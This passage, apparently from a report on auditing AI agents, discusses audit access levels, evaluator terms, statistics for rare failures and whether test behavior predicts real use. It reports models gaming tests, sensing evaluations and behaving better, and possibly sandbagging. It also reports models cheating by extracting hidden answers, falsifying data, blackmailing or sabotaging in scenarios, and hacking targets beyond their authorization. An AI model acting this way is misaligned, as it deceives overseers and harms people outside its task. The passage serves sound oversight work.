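5. Give an independent team the claim and its definitions, but not the original results, and have it write its own tasks and scoring. A team that borrows everything from the first will repeat its mistakes.

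Overlapping confidence intervals are a poor test of agreement. Suppose an agent makes stray deletions in 4 of 40 runs in one harness and 10 of 40 in another. The 95 percent intervals, about 3 to 24 percent and 13 to 41 percent, overlap even though the second rate is two and a half times the first. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would still count as agreement. If the true rate is 10 percent in both harnesses, a tester needs about 620 runs in each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the rates are within five percentage points.

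When a failure is rare, requiring the same strict result in both harnesses can reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in 5,000 tasks is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 55 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a deletion, and a 30 percent chance of doing so in both harnesses. The two sides could agree on a looser limit for the second harness, such as 1 in 300, which takes about 900 clean runs to show. The agent would pass that part of the test about 84 percent of the time.

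If the agent passes in its own harness but fails in the other, the developer can still claim that the product stays in its folder. The developer should name the harness in the claim and disclose the failure to customers who plan to use the model in other software.

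## Matching the conclusion to the auditor's access

The access that a developer gives an independent team limits both which tests the team can repeat and what it can conclude. Suppose an auditor buys the coding agent, tests it and finds no stray deletions. The agent may never try to leave its folder, or it may try every day until a permission check in the product stops it. An auditor who can switch off the check can find out which explanation is right.

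With black-box access, auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability of each possible next fragment of text. A developer may also let auditors fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or read company records and interview staff.

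| Access | Can support claims about | Cannot support claims about | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What customers get today | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Deletions that the agent attempts and the product blocks |
| API | Rates, limits and comparisons on inputs the auditor chooses | Why the model behaves as it does | An agent that deletes files only after reading a phrase nobody tested |
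| API without safeguards, or with visible reasoning | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and whether it mentions being tested | How often customers will see the behavior | A model that recognizes the test but doesn't write that down |
| Fine-tuning | Whether more training brings out a hidden ability | How often the released version uses that ability | An ability that the auditor's examples didn't bring out |
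| Weights and activations | What happens inside the model, and how well it resists attacks that use its internals | What the developer intended | A riskier version that only the company's staff use |
| Training records | What the developer trained the model on and rewarded | How the finished model behaves | A fault that arose only in this training run |
| Staff and governance documents | Whether the company followed its own release rules | How the model behaves | A fault that nobody at the company has noticed |

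These limits matter most when an auditor finds nothing. If the auditor had access only to the public product, finding no stray deletions is evidence about that product but weak evidence about the underlying model.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for the lack of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, which is very hard to find by sending queries, even for an auditor who has all the training data.

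Deeper access can also save a lot of testing. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its answer with a particular forbidden word, an auditor who sees only answers will find one such answer in every 10,000 on average, while one who sees the probabilities of all possible first words can read the figure from a single request.

### What black-box audits miss

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models were mostly black-box, as far as the public knew. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing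 the fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a harmful answer and look for the mechanism behind a failure. Fine-tuning the model shows how easily its safety training can be undone. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid it. They recommend white-box audits even for products that customers will only use as a black box, because these audits find more problems.

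"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that white-box access and company records allow much closer scrutiny. The first point is hard to dispute, since nobody can interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing what the auditor could look for. The second rested largely on research with open models, but there is now evidence from leading commercial ones.

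An auditor who can read a model's reasoning can look for evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, to see if the model would deliberately do badly. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, so an auditor who saw only the answers would have found nothing of concern. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that the model would be equally honest when it didn't suspect a test.

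A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness that the model put into words. Tools that read activations make mistakes, and a false-alarm rate of a few percent would account for much of that gap.

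An experiment on OpenAI's o3 is stronger evidence because researchers changed the model's reasoning and measured the effect on its behavior. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An auditor with ordinary API access could not have done this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through a run.

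Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo does these evaluations and would benefit from such a rule, but the rule is reasonable. If a developer needed activations to reach a conclusion, an outsider can't properly check that conclusion without them.

### The case for testing from outside

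In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask which kinds of access produce evidence about the particular system under audit. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights) and the finished model.

Access to a model's procedure, data or design can reveal likely problems. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who read the formula could have questioned it years earlier. The formula alone would not have shown which posts people saw, because the same procedure, data or design can produce models that behave very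 differently.

Only access to the finished model avoids this problem, so Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box access exposes few secrets, works before release, and lets auditors use one standard test on models with different designs. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about emphasis.

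They overstate the case when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. The o3 experiment is evidence against this. Their own list of open problems includes making sure that audit evidence reflects how a system behaves once people are using it.

Cen and Alur add that the auditor's presumption affects how much access a company will offer. The company does best by disclosing as little as possible if the auditor presumes compliance, but has a reason to open its records if the auditor presumes noncompliance.

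Testing the public product has advantages over private access. The auditor doesn't need the developer's cooperation, signs no confidentiality agreement, and tests the configuration that customers use. Anyone who doubts the result can buy the product and repeat the test. Such tests may be the best evidence available for a claim about how often the commercial version of the coding agent strays.

Access through a public account comes too late to inform the release decision, and the developer still has some control over it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* points out that companies can restrict accounts and block requests. Usage caps also limit the sample size. An auditor whose account allows 100 tasks a day would need a month to complete the 3,000 clean runs that support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the behavior's rate.

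### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust:

| Level | Time | Access | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks | API access to several versions, with visible reasoning and the option to turn filters off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
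| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, staff interviews | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The hardware supply chain and cryptography are sound, and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

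An AAL-1 auditor could test version 4.2 of the coding agent but would mostly rely on the developer's word that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor would check that claim and rerun some of the developer's own tests. An AAL-3 auditor would also find out if the developer changed the agent afterward. AAL-4 is for catching a developer that deliberately hides a second version.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators can already do it and it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, at $1 million or more, because the stakes are higher and the auditor relies less on the company's statements and looks beyond a single product. For example, a company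 might control its public product well but give wider permissions to an internal version that an AAL-1 auditor never hears about.

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" judged AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3) very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Auditors at both levels have to rule out undisclosed training runs, which requires the technically hard task of accounting for how the company uses its computing power. AAL-3 also needs accredited auditors who stay for years and an oversight body that can inspect their work. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement too. The paper estimated that if heavy investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

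The levels combine evidence about a model with evidence about the company that makes it, so a higher level isn't always better for a narrow claim. Someone who wants to know how often version 4.2 deviates from its intended behavior would learn more from 3,000 accurately scored black-box runs than from months of staff interviews.

### Claims that nobody may inspect

Vishwarupe and colleagues would sort the evidence for safety claims in conference papers into three disclosure tiers:

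- **Public:** The researchers release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and the claim gets full weight.
- **Controlled:** A confidential panel or approved auditors inspect the evidence, and the public gets a summary. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** No outsider may inspect the evidence. The researchers can mention the claim as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is ready for release.

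If a developer has good evidence it can't safely show anyone, readers can't distinguish that developer from one that is mistaken, so they have no basis for giving its claim more weight. The third tier may still seem unfair to such a developer.

Confidential review is hard to staff because there are few qualified reviewers, and some have ties to the companies they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes. Members would serve three-year terms and withdraw from any case involving someone they had worked with in the previous five years. The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle.

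Companies could avoid the scheme by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but developers usually justify a release in their own reports, which no conference reviews. Buyers and regulators can still apply the rule by refusing to rely on evidence that no independent person has seen.

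### Security, trade secrets and court orders

Deeper access involves risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor could work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and that leaked records of successful attacks could help criminals. An auditor who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

Testing can do damage even if nothing leaks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests that two outside evaluators ran with reduced safeguards. In one test, run by Irregular, the target's made-up name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026). But barring outside evaluators would not have prevented an incident a month earlier, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing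 AI models, during OpenAI's own experiments. Anyone who tests these models with weaker safeguards, inside or outside the company, needs better containment.

Developers can provide most of the access in the first table without sharing the weights. They can let auditors run experiments on company servers through an API, or have them work on monitored computers on company premises. Brundage and colleagues also propose preventing the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't tune the model to pass them. Secure hardware could protect the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer, but when Brundage and colleagues wrote, evaluators had tried such a system only on small models that were not in commercial use.

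Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing some records than others. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. An auditor can usually check a claim about the finished model's behavior without access to the training procedure, because the procedure can't show how the model behaves. A claim about why the model behaves that way is harder to check without that access.

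Courts hear the same objections and can overrule them. A judge can order a company to produce confidential material for a lawsuit under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The judges in the OpenAI and Anthropic copyright cases made both companies produce millions of chats, which a voluntary auditor could only have requested. But a judge orders only what is relevant and proportionate to the dispute, often long after the events. The protective order may also keep the evidence from the public.

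A court could also order an evaluator to disclose confidential findings, for example in a customer's lawsuit. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) allow the evaluator to comply if it tries to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment or a protective order, and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

### What evaluators actually get

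According to the same excerpts, evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish findings from models it hasn't released. This includes unreleased versions of a model, so findings about an early version could stay confidential after OpenAI releases the final one. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

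Evaluators who independently test the released model may publish without approval, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). For GPT-5, outside evaluators received early versions and the final candidates for launch. They could also ask OpenAI not to keep their test data, if technically feasible.

A right to approve reports brings back the missing denominator problem, because even if OpenAI never blocks an unfavorable report, readers can't tell how many findings the published ones were drawn from.

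METR got better terms in early 2026, when it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies provided their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. However, they could remove non-public information about themselves or leave the project unannounced, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

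METR is unusually open about the pressure on it. It says that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that they are wrong, but a financial auditor making the same admission would face questions about independence.

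In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, although METR's private version had over 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data, and the visits totaled six days.

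A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash in the United States.

Evaluators often have little time as well. These examples come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from published reports, with spot checks:

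| Model | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

These testing times may not be typical, because many companies don't publish theirs. All are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

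Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. That was better than issuing one based on whatever tests it could finish in time.

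## Judging whether behavior in tests predicts behavior in use

Even with plenty of time and access, an auditor tests the agent under arranged conditions, while a buyer wants to know how it will behave in ordinary work. Suppose version 4.2 of the coding agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a stray deletion. This result supports the claim that stray deletions will occur in at most 1 in 1,000 customer tasks only if the test tasks resemble the customers' tasks, the agent doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test, and the developer didn't train it to pass this particular test.

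### Test tasks and real tasks

Ordinary tasks may give an agent few chances to go wrong. If only one task in a hundred gives it a reason to leave its folder, 3,000 ordinary tasks include about 30 that do, and 30 clean results give an upper bound of 9.5 percent on how often it leaves when it has a reason to. A tester can get a much lower bound by designing all 3,000 tasks to give it a reason. But to estimate the rate in use, someone then has to find out how often customers' tasks do the same.

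Tests that tempt a model don't measure its everyday failure rate, and leaving out part of the product can distort the results further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test set in workplace software, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8 percent of runs. When OpenAI added the product's default instructions about asking for approval, the rate fell to 8.0 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the default instructions made little difference (3.4 and 3.0 percent).

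Tests can also contain opportunities to cheat that real work lacks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that the final measurement depended heavily on how those runs were counted. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A customer's project usually has no hidden answer to find, so counting the cheating runs as successes would overstate the model's usefulness. Counting them as failures could understate it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

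To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. It kept each earlier conversation, had the new model produce the final turn, and used another model to simulate the replies from software tools. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

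OpenAI checked how realistic the replays were by showing GPT-5.6 Sol the original and replayed versions and asking which was real. Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. That is fairly good, though Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because customers bring different tasks. An earlier simulation of ChatGPT conversations by Williams and colleagues underestimated one kind of misbehavior about twentyfold, which is a reason for similar caution.

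### Evaluation awareness

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers it thought they were testing it. A model's output does not always include such a direct statement, so testers usually have another model search the tested model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness.

OpenAI measures both "metagaming" and "oversight gaming" this way. Metagaming is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which such reasoning seems to have led to the graded behavior, so the test no longer measures what the testers intended. Oversight gaming matters more to an auditor but is harder to establish, because reading a model's reasoning can't prove what caused its behavior.

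The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives these rates of evaluation awareness:

| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Various models | OpenAI staff's original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of those tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of those tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, "xhigh" effort | 41.1% |
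| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |

Astra's rate was much higher in Apollo's staged scenarios than in replayed office work, so a rate describes a model in a particular test. The method also affects the rate. Apollo's figure for GPT-5.5 was 52 percent in the test described earlier, compared with 27.7 percent here.

These rates also exclude awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is often shorter than Sol's and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs, so the rise from 2.8 to 9.6 percent may understate the real change.

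OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model. Clean test results for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore warrant at least as much caution as those for GPT-6 Astra.

#### Why it weakens clean results most

A model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test. The tester then can't tell from good behavior whether the model would behave as well for a customer, though any misbehavior is still evidence that the model can misbehave.

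When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 runs prove that Astra can do this, but the low rate is much less informative. Apollo had only three days for testing and said, as quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

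An auditor might try to fix this by discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test. If the coding agent did so in 41.1 percent of 3,000 clean runs, 1,767 would remain, and the upper bound on its deletion rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 percent. That bound is still too low if the agent suspected a test in some of the remaining runs without saying so. If it suspected a test in all of them and deletes files only when it doesn't suspect one, the 3,000 runs provide no upper bound on its deletion rate in real use.

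The same problem affects a claim OpenAI made when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The system card is more careful, stating that the test covers only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks. It also reports that Astra reasoned about grading much more in this test than in the replayed office work, mostly considering whether the task was intentionally impossible.

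Evaluation awareness can also weaken evidence of misbehavior, because a model may act carelessly if it thinks its environment isn't real. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

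If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds. The 60 runs are strong evidence that Astra attacked in a simulation, though claiming that it would do so on a real network requires more evidence. The institute is running further experiments.

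### Training that improves only the test score

A developer that finds a failure in testing will usually train the model not to repeat it. That training may correct the behavior in general or only in cases that resemble the test. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, demonstrates the problem. In its three tests, a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average. The researchers then trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. Ordinary examples lowered the rate to 15 percent. Examples with more ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent,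 or to about 1 percent when the researchers used nearly three times as much of that material.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Another training set consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These looked quite different from the test, where the model itself faces the dilemma. Training on them lowered the test score just as far with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the separate audit. An auditor who saw only the test scores could not have told which training had worked more broadly.

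The difference also showed up in a released product. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on cases similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models. The separate audits also cover a limited set of situations, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee good behavior in use either.

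A quick repair before release also raises the question of whether behavior in tests predicts behavior in use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with some safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests in one of its biological misuse tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The repair may well extend to other requests, but the original test can't show this, so an auditor should test the updated variant on new requests of the same kind.

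Tests written after training has finished are better evidence, because the developer can't have trained on them. In one such test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find a way past a restriction in 64 percent of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 percent. Similar tasks may still have appeared in training, so the auditor should ask the developer whether they did. The auditor should also keep some tests secret and replace any that the developer has seen.

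### Could the test have found the behavior?

Elicitation means drawing a behavior out of a model. A tester who uses too few prompts, leaves out tools or gives the model too little time may miss the behavior. The model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

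Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agent tends to delete files in some unusual situation. A clean test result should lower that estimate to about 2 percent if the test would find such a tendency 90 percent of the time, but only to about 18 percent if it would find it 10 percent of the time. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so a report needs to include evidence of how likely the test was to find the tendency.

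One way to get that evidence is to plant a known behavior:

1. Someone outside the test team trains several copies of the agent to misbehave, each in a different situation. One copy might delete old files when the disk is nearly full.
2. That person mixes these copies with unaltered ones and doesn't tell the testers which are which.
3. The testers examine every copy with the methods, time and access that they will have in the real audit.
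4. The auditor counts the planted behaviors they found and the false alarms they raised.

If the testers find 18 of 20 planted behaviors, their method probably finds behaviors of this kind between 68 and 99 percent of the time. Planting behaviors checks the whole search, whereas planting deletions in transcripts checks only the grader. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

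The weakness of this method is that planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. An auditor should therefore vary how the copies are trained and include some behaviors that rarely appear.

An easier check is to run the test on an older model that is known to misbehave. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack caught GPT-5.6 Sol about half the time, so the test can detect misbehavior, even though Astra scored zero. However, a model could also score zero because it was better at recognizing the test.

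### The Volkswagen emissions tests

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the "Volkswagen problem", the difficulty of protecting AI safety tests from deception. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. In 2015, after regulators investigated, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognized laboratory tests and turned up the emissions controls during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

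Two cars were enough to expose the problem because the excess was huge and appeared on drive after drive. Cars of the same model ran the same software, so the cause was unlikely to be limited to one car. The laboratory results made a broken engine unlikely, and the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment worked. The road tests didn't have to prove deliberate cheating, since regulators could order more tests and question the company.

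An auditor can use the basic design by giving an agent the same tasks in an obvious test and in a realistic setting. But the sample must be far larger if the behavior is rare. If an agent makes a stray deletion in one task out of a thousand, two runs have only a 0.2 percent chance of catching it.

Anyone can test a car on the open road, but the auditor of an AI agent has no real equivalent. Even a realistic imitation of a customer's computer is still a test, and the agent may recognize it. Also, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, while a model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. A gap between behavior in tests and behavior in use is therefore good evidence that the test result is misleading, but not that the developer cheated.

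### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice considered prompts that one side had written for the lawsuit. Getty, a photo agency, sued the company behind the Stable Diffusion image-generating models. It claimed trade mark infringement because some of the generated images carried imitations of its Getty or iStock watermarks.

Both sides agreed that Getty had to prove its case separately for each version, because the versions had different training data and filters. For each one, it had to show that, more likely than not, at least one user in the United Kingdom had received an image with each brand's watermark.

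Getty's side wrote prompts meant to produce watermarks, many of them copied or reworded from captions on its website. Experts for both sides agreed that the results were a "proof of existence" and did not show how often watermarks appeared. The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore asked whether real users would type such prompts.

The best evidence was a random sample of 10,000 prompts from real users of the two newest versions. Only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and it was the ordinary phrase "a flower in the middle of the desert". Getty objected that the sample was too small, but it had agreed to the procedure beforehand. Smith rejected the prompts based on captions but accepted short ones containing "news photo" or "vector art", because there was evidence that real people used those phrases.

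| Version | Getty's prompts | Real use | Finding on UK users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Both watermarks | Users had reported iStock watermarks | At least one probably received each watermark |
| 2.1 | Getty watermarks only | Users had posted images with Getty watermarks | At least one probably received a Getty watermark |
| XL and 1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts, then four images in separate experiments | No reports after release | The only evidence was contrived |

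Getty's one example of real use for XL dated from March 4, 2023, more than a month before the public release. Stability's staff were still removing watermarked pictures from the training data at the time, so Smith gave the example no weight as evidence about the released version. But she accepted reports from users abroad, because nobody had suggested that the models behaved differently by country. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) notes that the court also considered how users accessed each version. Stability was not responsible for early versions that a university group had published on its own pages.

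Stability's tests had the opposite weakness from Getty's. Stability took 1,000 random prompts from an earlier collection of real prompts, made 4,000 images with each of four versions of the model, and got no watermarks. However, there was good evidence that real users had received watermarks from two of those versions, 1.4 and 2.1. Since the test missed the behavior in those two, the lack of watermarks from the newer versions was weak evidence that they didn't produce them. Smith found the test of "extremely limited value" for determining how likely watermarks were.

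The 2,600 failed attempts are more informative, because similar prompts had produced watermarks in the older versions. They suggest that the newer versions produce watermarks less often, though the four later images show that they still can. A scientist would conclude no more than that, but Smith had to decide whether Getty had proved its case, and Getty offered no statistical evidence of how likely watermarks were. She also relied on Stability's internal messages and the lack of complaints to infer that accidental watermarks were no longer a problem in real use of XL after its release, and had never been one in version 1.6.

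### Evidence from real use

Sampling customers' records, as the parties did with the 10,000 prompts, is the most direct way to learn what customers receive. Sampling also largely avoids evaluation awareness, since models showed signs of it in only 0.76 percent of OpenAI's original staff tasks.

Privacy limits who can read the records. For the coding agent, the auditor could pick task numbers at random and have a program on the developer's servers remove names and grade each record. The auditor would receive only the counts for each version. A few reviewers bound by confidentiality would read the flagged records and a random selection of the rest to measure the program's errors.

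This protection could make it impossible to tell whether a deletion was stray, because it removes folder names. The sample also leaves out customers who don't let the developer keep records. These may be the companies with the most sensitive files, so the auditor should report how much of the agent's use the sample covers.

Monitoring after release covers more tasks than a sample can. OpenAI monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra operates software tools. Like any grader, a monitor misses some cases, so the developer has to correct its count, and a correction measured on one model may not be accurate for the next. In OpenAI's own tests, monitors that read only the model's reasoning detected less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

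Monitoring also comes too late for the first customers. A developer can limit the harm by releasing the agent first to a small group with good backups. If that group runs about 30,000 tasks without a stray deletion, the result would support a stray-deletion rate of at most 1 in 10,000 before the wider release, provided that the developer checks the disks and the group's work resembles other customers' work.

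If the auditor has access to a model's activations, they can provide useful evidence before release. Researchers can look for an activation pattern that appears when the model recognizes a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model misbehaves more often, the original clean result was probably too favorable, although suppressing the pattern may also have disrupted something else. If nothing changes, either the model behaves well regardless or the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern. To find out which, they can try the method on a copy trained to misbehave unless it detects signs of a test.

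## Defending the evidence before a court or regulator

An auditor who has traced, counted, scored and repeated the runs may still have to defend the result to a regulator or to a judge unfamiliar with test harnesses. In a US court, whether a model's output is admissible depends largely on what a party wants to prove with it.

### Output as conduct and output as proof

Sometimes the dispute is about the output itself. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters offered the output to show what ChatGPT wrote, not to show that the accusation was true. (A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, for reasons unrelated to the output's admissibility.) The song lyrics and news articles in the copyright cases are the same kind of evidence.

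A party can also offer a model's output as proof of some other fact. The customer with the missing folder might give a chatbot the disk log, ask what happened, and show the jury the chatbot's answer that the coding agent deleted the files. That answer is useful only if it is correct. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who got into trouble for using ChatGPT to help write a report.

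The hearsay rule treats a human statement differently depending on what it is offered to prove. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The rule doesn't apply if the only question is whether somebody said the words.

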